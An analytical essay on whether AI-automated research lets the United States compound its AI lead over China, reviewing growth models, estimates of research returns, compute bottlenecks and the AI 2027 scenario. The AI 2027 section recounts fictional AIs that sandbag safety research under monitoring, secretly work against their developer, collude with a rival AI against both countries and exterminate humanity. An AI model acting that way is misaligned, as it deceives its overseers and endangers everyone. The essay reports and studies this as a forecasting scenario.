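# Whether an AI lead compounds once AI does the research, and what that means for the United States and China

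## The argument that an AI lead compounds

AI companies in the United States and China now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. If better systems make research faster, the country with the best systems will also improve them fastest, and a small lead could grow by itself. Proponents of this argument expect the leader, currently the United States, to pull further ahead of every follower. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Vincent Chow, 2026) gives the popular version, that the first country or company whose AI can improve itself would cement "an unassailable lead". The main evidence against this is that Chinese laboratories have reproduced American advances within months and with fewer chips.

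The way laboratories improve their models helps explain why an AI lead might compound. A laboratory can use more compute, meaning the chips and data centres that train and run AI and the processing they supply, or it can find software advances, meaning better algorithms, training data and code. To find these advances, a researcher tries an idea in a small experiment and keeps it if it works. The laboratory then combines the successful ideas in one large training run, which can take three months or more. The experiments, the final training run and the AI systems that help with the research all need compute.

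AI R&D automation means AI systems doing some or all of this research and engineering, and it is already partly under way. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite figures from the American company Anthropic, where the AI-written share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of the company's research and development work with people giving only broad oversight, and by August it did 26%. Neither figure measures how much faster research is going, because a laboratory can have AI write most of its code and still wait as long as before for chips or good ideas.

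Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its own successor. This might lead to an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less.

### Five premises

Set out in steps, the argument for a compounding lead runs like this:

1. AI systems speed up AI research.
2. Better AI systems speed it up more.
3. The leader gets this speed-up first.
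4. Spillover, the passing of methods and capabilities from leader to follower, is slower than the leader's acceleration.
5. The gap that results matters, militarily, economically or politically.

The first premise alone gives a one-off gain. If AI tools doubled every researcher's output and then stayed as they were, the leader would move at double speed for a while, and followers would do the same once they had similar tools. Compounding also needs the second premise. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces AI systems that enlarge it again. Once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, the compute of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands.

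Software matters most here because a laboratory can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. But Chan and colleagues also list four frictions: ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out; experiments need compute, and training needs data; some tasks may resist automation; and some processes, such as long training runs, take a fixed amount of time. The evidence is mixed on the compute bottleneck, the limit that remains when researchers are plentiful but chips for experiments are not.

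The third premise looks almost true by definition, since a company can use its newest model internally before anyone else sees it. Qi Ruifeng (祁瑞峰, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), observes that a leading model is both a product the industry sells and a tool for making the next model. But if a company sells its best model, followers with access can use it for their own research too. The premise is therefore strongest where the leader withholds its best systems.

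Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Daniel Kokotajlo gave an early defence of it in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), which imagines technological progress running 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. Innovations would still escape through leaks, spies and products that rivals can copy. Kokotajlo argued that these channels would not speed up by the same factor, because people and institutions would still leak at human speed. He said he was not confident in this, and new technology could make spying easier or harder.

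He also answered the common objection that no single project can out-innovate the rest of the world combined. In his toy model, every project draws on a public pool of innovations plus its own private hoard, so the project with the largest hoard leads. That project only has to out-innovate its nearest rival, because it can also use whatever everyone else publishes.

Qi gives a second reason for worry, from the Chinese side. Until recently, progress in American models also helped China catch up through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. American companies are now trying to prevent this while using their own models more heavily in research, so less of their progress may be reaching China just as their models do more to speed up their own research. But Qi says there is not yet enough evidence that a structural difference in research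 speed has formed.

The fifth premise comes in stronger and weaker forms. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness* states the strong form in the chapter *the free world must prevail*, claiming that those with superintelligence "will wield complete dominance over those who don't". Chan and colleagues argue more cautiously that a state might turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. They add that even superhuman systems would have to wait for physical experiments and supply chains, and that the spread of capabilities to other actors could preserve some checks on power.

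### The fast-follower reply

A fast follower is a developer that reproduces the leader's advances soon after they appear, usually at lower cost. Followers may be able to keep up because they learn which direction succeeded, often just from seeing the product, and skip the failed experiments that the leader had to pay for. Yao Shunyu of the Chinese company Tencent said on a panel of Chinese AI leaders, which Geopolitechs reported in *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, that once somebody has shown that a technical path works, Chinese teams can catch up fast and in some areas do better. Tang Jie, another panellist, thought, however, that the gap with American models may not have narrowed.

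Automation does not obviously remove the asymmetry. A follower's own models will eventually be good enough to automate its research too, so its research will also accelerate, only later than the leader's. And if ideas get harder to find near the frontier, the leader faces that difficulty first, while the follower is still working through ideas that others have already found.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society goes further and rejects the idea of a race. Graylin argues that AI development has no finish line, and that the best models keep improving while competitors can and will replicate them. In Graylin's view, any advantage built on software and know-how is temporary because they are nearly impossible to secure. Graylin also argues that as models become cheap and interchangeable, adoption matters most, meaning the use of AI across an economy, government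 or army. A country can do this well with models slightly behind the best.

This is a serious reply, but nearly all the evidence for it comes from a period when human researchers set the pace, so it shows only that followers can copy a leader who moves at ordinary speed. Graylin and Kokotajlo use the same historical case, the four years between the first American atomic bomb and the first Soviet one. Graylin cites it to show how briefly a monopoly lasts, and Kokotajlo to show how long a lead can survive even when the rival has spies inside the project. Four years was short enough in the 1940s for the Soviet Union to restore a balance, but it would be a very long time in a field that had sped up tenfold.

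RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) treats the two views as descriptions of two regimes, one in which imitation erodes early leads and one in which feedback entrenches them. If that is right, whether a lead compounds depends on the relative strength of imitation and feedback.

### Lag, gap and catch-up time

People disagree partly because they measure a lead in different ways. Calendar lag is how long ago the leader reached the follower's present capability. The capability gap is the difference in their abilities at a given moment. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped.

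Suppose a leader is six months ahead and both sides have been improving at the same steady pace of one unit of progress a month. The lag is six months, the gap is six units and the catch-up time is six months. While the pace is steady, the three measures are the same number, so people use them interchangeably without error.

Suppose the leader's research now speeds up to ten times its old pace. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could reach that pace within about a year and a half of full automation, if returns to research stay as high as some estimates suggest and no other bottleneck appears.

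**(a) The follower accelerates in the same way, six months later.** During those six months the leader gains 60 units. The follower gains six, which brings it to where the leader stood when the acceleration began. From then on both gain ten units a month. The follower is still six months behind, but the gap has grown from six units to 60, or five years of progress at the old pace. If the leader stopped, the follower would still need only six months to catch up at its new pace.

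**(b) The follower never accelerates.** The gap widens by nine units every month. The lag also grows, by nearly a month each month, because the follower takes ten months to cover ground the leader covered in one.

**(c) Progress reaches a ceiling.** If no improvement is possible beyond 120 units above the leader's starting point, the leader reaches that limit after 12 months and stops. A follower that accelerated six months after the leader reaches it in month 18, so the five-year gap closes in half a year.

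Here is how matters stand 18 months after the leader's acceleration began:

| Case | Calendar lag | Capability gap, in old-pace progress | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Follower accelerates six months late | 6 months | 5 years | 6 months |
| (b) Follower never accelerates | about 17 months | 14 years | 14 years |
| (c) As in (a), with a ceiling | none | none | none |

Case (a) is hard to interpret because both sides can cite it. People who expect fast followers to keep up can point to a lag that has not changed in 18 months, while people who think leads compound can point to a gap ten times as large as before. For scale, ChatGPT had not yet been released five years before late 2026. A stable lag therefore cannot refute the compounding argument by itself, and a growing gap does not show that the follower has lost the ability to catch up.

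The argument's starting point is fairly realistic. According to a comment under *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on October 23, has a score on an index by the research group Epoch AI that an American model first exceeded on April 23. This comparison measures the lag between released models, so it excludes any models that either side is using only internally.

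Five years may not be enough to matter. Kokotajlo's benchmark was 30 years, because he thought that at several points in the industrial era the strongest power could have beaten the whole world of 30 years earlier. A six-month lead would be worth 30 years only if progress ran 60 times as fast as it did in that era. At ten times the speed, the lead would have to be three years. (Kokotajlo valued a six-month lead at 15 to 150 years of Industrial Revolution progress, but his multiplier of 10 to 100 gives 5 to 50 years.)

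### From Good to Bostrom

The idea of AI improving AI is much older than the AI rivalry between the United States and China. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This argument covers the first two premises, but it compares machines with people and does not address competition between countries.

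In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom added the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, meaning technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Whether the front-runner gets one depends largely on takeoff speed, which in the present debate means how fast capability rises once AI does most AI research. Takeoff speed is separate from timelines, the forecasts of when AI will reach a given level, so a takeoff could be far off and still be sudden.

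Bostrom compared possible takeoffs with the gaps between superpowers in six technology races of the twentieth century, from the atomic bomb to human spaceflight. The gaps ranged from about one to 60 months. If a takeoff lasts days, a rival one month behind has not started when the leader finishes. If it lasts decades, several projects go through it at the same time. For takeoffs of intermediate length, the result depends on how the pace of progress changes along the way. In Bostrom's example, the leader is six months ahead and the takeoff lasts a year, with nine slow months followed by three explosive ones. The leader finishes three months before the follower's explosive phase begins.

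He also took imitation seriously, comparing it to a headwind that slows the lead cyclist and shelters those behind. But a cyclist who drops too far back loses the shelter, and a laboratory too far behind may no longer be able to use the leader's discoveries. If the comparison holds, spillover could keep a small gap from widening but not a large one.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, granted part of this in KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book. He agreed that very fast change could produce a decisive strategic advantage, especially if it took the world by surprise. Short of that, he wrote, "I don't see much reason to think of AI as exceptional."

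Evidence on the first two premises now comes from estimates of whether software alone can keep the loop going, and from measurements of research speed inside leading AI companies, including Anthropic. The *AI 2027* scenario, in which the American lead is small, is a hard test of the third premise, and so is Chinese researchers' and officials' interest in self-improving systems of their own. The fourth premise has the most evidence bearing on it: the record of Chinese laboratories since DeepSeek R1, the dispute over distillation, a calibrated formula for catch-up time, and the American chip controls, which could turn case (a) into case (b) if they keep a follower's research from accelerating. RAND's economic model tests the same premise differently, because in it a lead can widen through data and reinvestment without self-improving AI. The fifth premise depends on what armies, governments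 and economies can do with a better model before a rival has one as good.

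## Estimates of whether AI research can speed itself up through software alone

The second premise, that better AI systems speed up AI research more, fails if ideas get harder to find too quickly. Several economists and forecasters have therefore tried to estimate whether each improvement in AI software speeds up research enough to offset the added difficulty of finding the next one. They usually hold the number of chips fixed and ask whether software improvements alone could sustain this feedback loop.

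### The growth model

Most of these forecasts adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In the version that appears in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, A stands for the efficiency of AI software and E for research effort:

growth rate of A = θ × E^λ ÷ A^β

The constant θ (theta) only sets the overall speed. The exponent λ (lambda) reflects how well researchers work in parallel. If they duplicate each other's work, λ is below 1, and doubling their number less than doubles the pace. The exponent β (beta) reflects how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

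While people do the research, E grows only as fast as laboratories can hire. Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E rises in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies with A^(λ−β), so each improvement raises it if λ is larger than β and lowers it if λ is smaller.

Forecasters usually express the returns to research effort as a ratio, r = λ/β. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time the total research effort to date doubles.

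Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the threshold with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. Each later doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and in theory the whole series, with infinitely many doublings, fits into eight months. Each doubling takes more papers than the last in both cases, but progress accelerates only if the number of papers needed less than doubles each time the number of researchers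 doubles.

If researchers do not get in each other's way, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. The table applies this formula starting from a doubling time of 30 days, Forethought's illustrative figure for the moment AI takes over all the research.

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for five doublings (32-fold) | Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) |
|---|---|---|---|
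| 0.7 | 35% longer | 296 days | 4.4 years |
| 1 | the same | 150 days | 300 days |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 121 days | 188 days |
| 3 | 37% shorter | 73 days | 80 days |

Software can still improve rapidly for a time when r is below 1. If r is 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year. Forethought says this is roughly comparable to what the best AI systems now gain in a year from software and new hardware combined.

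Once two rivals have both automated AI research, r determines whether the gap between them shrinks, grows or stays the same. Suppose the follower has as many chips as the leader and automates six months later. With r at 0.7, the leader is nearly four doublings ahead when the follower automates, but only about one doubling ahead a year after that, because the leader slows down first. With r at 1.2, the leader is nine doublings ahead when the follower automates and almost 16 ahead two months later. In the earlier example, where both sides settled at ten times their old pace, r is exactly 1, so the gap opens and then stays the same size.

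No technology improves forever, so r must eventually fall below 1, and the follower can then start to close the gap. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, guess that software could still become between a million and ten thousand trillion times more efficient after full automation, and call this a massive remaining uncertainty.

### What the data say about r

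Researchers can estimate r without waiting for automation, because human research faces the same diminishing returns. The best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess engine whose developers measure how much each update improves its play. Epoch AI converted these gains into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect, measured effort by the number of tests developers ran, and estimated r at 0.83. In four other fields, including computer vision, the central estimates were above 1, but each relied on a single average rate of progress. An earlier study put r at about 0.32 for the whole American economy, so returns in software look high by comparison.

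Estimates for language models are more relevant here. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, used the number of research papers to measure effort, and their highest central estimate of r, about 1.9, was for language models. But counting papers on language misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. So they also measured research inputs using OpenAI's staff and compute, which grew slightly faster than software efficiency, putting r just below 1. This second measure omits academic research, whose inputs probably grew more slowly, so the true value may be higher.

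Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They doubled it because better training makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous, then raised it to about 4 to allow for improvements that come after a model's main training run. They then lowered it to 3 because the supply of chips for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get the easy gains from each larger generation of hardware, and to 1.2 because returns tend to get worse with time. The final figure depends on these five rough judgements, and changing almost any of them could move it across the threshold.

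Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to the model's assumption that enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. This assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, the research output per unit of compute on those tasks. An explosion needs returns above 1 on both, because the tasks that still need people limit progress if only efficiency improves, and the same chips have to cover more and more tasks if only capability improves. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability, well above the threshold, but only 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion occurs in 49% of simulations.

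| Source | Basis | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chess engine | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Forethought, citing Epoch AI | Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, counting papers | about 1.9 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models, OpenAI's staff and compute | just below 1 | none |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision, with adjustments | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
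| Tadepalli | Efficiency only | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

Only one of these ranges lies entirely above 1, and it comes from the paper count, which Ho and Whitfill say has flaws. The data are compatible with both a lead that grows by itself and one that shrinks back after an initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden also estimate the size of the jump. They imagine replacing each researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and estimate that this would make software progress eight times as fast at first, with a range from two to 32. Combining this with their range for r, they give a probability of about 60% that more than three years of AI progress would fit into less than one year, and about 20% that more than ten years would. They also give a probability of roughly 20% to an explosion faster than the median forecast in *AI 2027*. They do not expect 30 years of progress in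 one year without a major change in how AI works.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong the loop is now, before AI research is fully automated. It measures AI progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score for AI models, and calculates that each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to accelerate without additional staff or chips. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them imply a gain of about 9% per point since coding agents appeared, though the figure has been rising. On this rough calculation, AI was making research faster in September 2026, but continued acceleration still depended on more chips and people.

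### What happens when chips stay fixed

The severity of the compute bottleneck depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra labour can make up for missing compute, for instance by choosing experiments better. If it is below 1, compute caps the speed of research, however many researchers there are.

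Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this elasticity at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they could measure how strongly companies shifted their spending towards it. They estimated an elasticity of 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute.

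Whitfill and Wu then assumed instead that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest current models, not just more compute. Models grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive even as compute became cheaper. Under this assumption the elasticity was about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments. They argue that software progress could then explode only if it would also accelerate with a fixed number of human researchers, which they find implausible.

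The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that the second estimate in particular "could be badly wrong". Their staff numbers also include employees who are not researchers.

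Ho and Whitfill consider an intermediate case, with an elasticity of exactly 1. They estimate that about two-thirds of research spending goes to compute. If compute stops growing, only the remaining third of the input responds to automation, so r falls by a factor of three. All their estimates drop below 1, including the one for language models. Davidson and Houlden made the same kind of adjustment but reduced r by only a quarter, and much of the disagreement about a software explosion comes from this difference. Dividing by three would have put their central estimate near 0.5 instead of 1.2. They chose the smaller cut partly because the number of near-frontier experiments had not been growing, so past progress cannot have depended on having more of them.

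Software progress could also speed up a lot before a bottleneck takes effect. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a case with an elasticity slightly below 1, where an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already changed by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson accepted this as evidence against a severe bottleneck, but thought the evidence was weaker if progress depends on large experiments.

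There is some evidence that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports this finding from research at the University of Chicago. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which brings large gains when training compute is plentiful but relatively small ones when it is scarce.

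This also casts doubt on the estimates of r. Chips and software improved together, so some of the software gains credited to researchers may have been possible only because they had more computing power. Epoch AI found that efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which measured it at a fixed level of ability, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden cut their estimate of r by almost half for this reason. However, laboratories can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments, and AI researchers might get better at this.

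### A follower with fewer chips

These papers are about AI research in general, but their results have different consequences for rivals with unequal numbers of chips. Suppose two countries have equally good software and equally many researchers, but the leader has four times as many chips. Suppose also that research speed is the harmonic mean of researchers and chips, a simple case in which neither can fully replace the other. Before automation, the leader's research is 1.6 times as fast as the follower's. If both then get unlimited AI researchers, the leader's research speeds up fivefold and the follower's only twofold, making the leader's four times as fast as the follower's. The leader gains more because its main constraint was a shortage of researchers, which automation removes, while the follower is still short of chips.

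If labour can replace compute, the follower is better off. It still runs a quarter as many AI researchers as the leader, but two doublings of software efficiency make up for that, and it may be able to copy them from the leader. The same r applies to both, so the follower's research can accelerate by itself if the leader's can. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's potential AI workforce is equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. A follower with one-hundredth of that compute would have the equivalent of 200,000, many times the staff of any leading AI company.

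A severe compute bottleneck therefore makes an explosion less likely but gives the country with more chips a lasting advantage. Without the bottleneck, an explosion is more likely, but having fewer chips does not prevent the follower from having one too. The follower's main problem is then its late start, which could still be serious if r is above 1, as the example of a six-month delay showed. For its lead to grow explosively without the follower being able to catch up, the leader would need some further advantage, such as secret methods or enough chips to pass a minimum scale that the follower cannot reach.

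Such a minimum could arise if some algorithms work only at large scale. A follower might copy these algorithms from the leader instead of finding them itself, but it would benefit less from them without large training runs of its own.

### Why experts disagree

In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on automated AI research with participants from leading AI companies, government and academia. In their workshop report, *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) found that people often talked past each other because they pictured automation proceeding in different ways.

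Some expected AI to take over a growing share of research, with productivity gains rising from perhaps 20% to tenfold and eventually a thousandfold. Others thought automation might spread in the same way but yield too little further progress, so capabilities would level off early. A third scenario is named after Amdahl's law, the principle in computing that if only some parts of a system get faster, the slow parts limit the speed of the whole. For example, AI might write the code and run the experiments while people still had to devise new research programmes. Finally, progress might keep creating new kinds of work that only people can do, so research would become very fast and people would remain central to it.

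The parameter r distinguishes the first two pictures, explosion and fizzle, but is of little use for assessing the other two, because most estimates of what it implies assume full automation. If people remain essential, China's supply of capable researchers still matters, and the record of fast followers is a better guide to the future.

New data might not settle the dispute, because each side can explain away unfavourable evidence. When AI systems struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools. When AI automates more research tasks, one side sees the feedback loop getting stronger, but the other can reply that these tasks were the easiest to specify and check, so rapid progress only brings the next obstacle closer. Toner and colleagues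 note that if no bottleneck has appeared, it may not exist or may not have taken effect yet.

Tadepalli is more hopeful about data, calculating that knowing how fast AI efficiency is improving would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other inputs together. No explosion occurs in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but one occurs in 85% of the fifth where it improves fastest. However, this calculation assumes that Tadepalli's model is right, and the model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Better efficiency data would not show whether labour can replace that compute.

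Ho and Whitfill propose testing this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Other experiments could check whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Both kinds of experiment would avoid some of the problems with historical data, in which staff, chips and software all grew at once. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, and few organisations outside the leading AI companies have that much.

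## The AI 2027 scenario and its small American lead

If AI research begins to accelerate by itself, the size of the lead at that moment could matter a great deal. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued this in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He thought a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological advantage in the 1991 Gulf War, which he put at 20 to 30 years. In a fast intelligence explosion, even a lead of a few months might be decisive, because it could be the difference between having roughly human-level AI and having systems far beyond it.

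Aschenbrenner also wanted a lead for safety. A country two years ahead could pause for six months during the explosion to make sure it could control its systems, but a country two months ahead would have no time to spare. He did not expect the American lead to last by default. China could build power plants faster, and security at American laboratories was so weak that China could steal their algorithms or even a finished model. He doubted that a shortage of advanced chips would stop China, since its factories could already make chips with the same generation of manufacturing technology as Nvidia's A100, the best AI chip of 2021.

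### A six-month lead enters the explosion

In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors imagined such an explosion month by month in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*. They thought 2027 was the most likely single year for it, though their median forecasts were later. The leading American company in the story is the fictional OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent.

AI 2027 measures acceleration with a research multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI as it would in three weeks without it, counting time waiting for experiments.

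| Date in the scenario | OpenBrain's AI | Research multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 helps with coding and research | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 is almost as good an engineer as the top human experts | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 takes over all coding | 4 |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 copies do most of the research | 10 |
| August 2027 | AI matches the best human researchers | 25 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | 50 |

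These figures overstate how much AI progress speeds up overall, because about half of ordinary progress comes from adding compute, which does not happen any faster. In June, for example, overall progress is only about five times as fast as normal.

DeepCent is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026, when China has 12% of the world's AI compute. The Chinese government starts merging the country's AI research into one project around DeepCent, with a huge data centre at a nuclear power plant. But weaker models still hold back Chinese research, so in February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2 (the numbers that make up the trained model). They use an insider's credentials to copy the file in pieces from about 25 servers in under two hours. By then, OpenBrain has had Agent-2 to itself for only about a month.

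OpenBrain keeps a shorter lead after the theft. DeepCent works at about half OpenBrain's pace, mainly because it has fewer chips, and OpenBrain soon has better models. In August DeepCent is two months behind, down from six in mid-2026, but the capability gap has grown because AI has sped up research. DeepCent's multiplier is now 10 and OpenBrain's is 25. Six months of work at a multiplier of 1.5 produces nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress, while two months at multipliers between 10 and 25 produces roughly two to four years of it. By then the United States has caught the last Chinese spy, so DeepCent has to train its next models itself.

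### What the lead decides

In September, OpenBrain finds signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. Agent-4 does better on some safety research when its monitors add random noise to it, as if it had been holding back. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to stop using Agent-4, knowing that DeepCent is only two months behind. AI 2027 has two endings, which diverge from this point.

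In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, as OpenBrain's lead is too small for it to feel safe stopping. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers major concessions in exchange for a pause, but the United States refuses because it is winning. OpenBrain's next model, Agent-5, pursues its own goals, as does China's best model. The two AI systems make a deal at the expense of both countries, and their jointly designed successor exterminates humanity in 2030.

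In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4, which had reached a multiplier of 70, and replaces it with a model that is easier to monitor but has a multiplier of only 20. In November, as DeepCent catches up, the President forces the five next-largest American AI projects to sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times China's. DeepCent still matches OpenBrain by December, but the extra chips put OpenBrain ahead again by February 2028, with a multiplier of 200 to DeepCent's 150. By then American cyberattacks are also slowing Chinese progress by 40%. The Chinese AI is misaligned and betrays China in a secret deal with its stronger American counterpart.

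OpenBrain uses its lead much as Aschenbrenner recommended, but the lead is only two months, and OpenBrain regains it by taking over its competitors' chips. *AI 2027* recommends neither of its endings. In July 2026 its authors called for a verified slowdown by the United States and China, so that the transition would take perhaps a decade instead of a year, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported. Aschenbrenner had dismissed such a treaty as fanciful because each side would have too much to gain from breaking it.

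### Why a fivefold advantage shrinks

Many readers thought the scenario underestimated China. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* replied that Chinese companies had excellent researchers but too few chips. It estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, and projected that these shares would stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies were spending roughly a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips in 2025, and export controls made their compute about 60% more expensive.

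A fivefold advantage might seem to guarantee more than the three to six months' lead that the authors forecast. But chips help a project only if it can use them, and the American ones were spread over many companies and over uses other than AI development. Google, probably the largest holder, had about 15% of the world's advanced compute and used some of it for other purposes. OpenAI had 5–10%. The authors expected China to concentrate its chips much more:

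| Forecast for 2026–2027 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's advanced AI chips | 75% | 15% |
| Share held by the leading project | 15–20% | 10% |
| Leading project's part of the national total | 20–27% | 67% |

The leading American project would therefore have only 1.5 to 2 times as much compute as the Chinese one. If the United States also put two-thirds of its chips into one project, that project would have 50% of the world total, restoring the full fivefold advantage, as happens in the slowdown ending.

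*AI 2027* calls its assumptions conservative, because in its story China centralises quickly and almost completely, while the United States barely centralises and enforces its export controls poorly. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a later Astral Codex Ten post by co-author Scott Alexander, puts total American compute at ten times China's. If each country concentrated its compute as much as the scenario assumes, the leading American project would have three to four times as much as its Chinese rival.

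### A workforce 1,000 times larger

Another objection was that China could make up for its lack of chips with talent. It has about four times the population of the United States and awards twice as many doctorates in science and engineering. The authors replied that the United States recruits from the whole world and was probably ahead in algorithms. They added that algorithmic secrets leak too easily for either country to get far ahead. They also argued that extra researchers achieve little without extra compute. They estimated that progress would be only 25 times as fast even if AI made the research workforce 1,000 times larger and every member were as good as the best human researchers.

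The calculation comes from *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025). It assumes 30 times as many researchers as a leading company employs, each working 30 times as fast, or about 900 times as much labour. Researchers working 30 times as fast on the same chips would have only one-thirtieth as much compute for each hour of their own work. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that this would cut the researchers' progress per working hour to 22% of normal, so the company would progress about seven times as fast, not 30. Having 30 times as many researchers would then triple the pace, since they could design experiments more carefully and stop unpromising ones early. Making them all as good as the company's best researchers would multiply the pace by another 2.5. But copies of the same AI share the same blind spots, which would roughly halve it, to about 26 times normal.

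The evidence for these steps is thin. The 22% is extrapolated from a guess that researchers with a tenth of their current compute would work 40% as fast. Six AI safety researchers had given a median answer of 60%, which Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered because research at the leading companies uses more compute. Another estimate, based on a survey of five current or former employees of such companies, came to 24. A third method, which multiplied many separate gains, gave 417, but Kokotajlo and Lifland discounted it because it felt too high. Davidson and Houlden's eightfold estimate was for a similar workforce, but it didn't include the gain from making everyone as good as the best.

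The authors concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" beside a thousandfold increase. However, the leading American project's compute advantage is also small. If the estimates in *Takeoff Forecast* hold for smaller changes too, two to four times as many researchers would speed up algorithmic progress by about 25–55%, and 1.5 to 2 times as much compute for experiments by only about 20–30%. Until research is automated, a talent advantage of this size could therefore outweigh the project's extra compute in algorithmic research, although more chips also allow larger training runs. The authors' conclusion is more convincing once AI does the research, because the number of AI researchers then depends on chips.

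If algorithms leak so easily that China's talent cannot put it far ahead, the same leaks limit how far the United States can get ahead through better algorithms. The remaining lead would be mostly in compute, which followers cannot copy. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) projects that the share of the leading company's compute used for research experiments will rise from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027, while running the AI researchers themselves will take only about 6%.

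### Criticisms and replies

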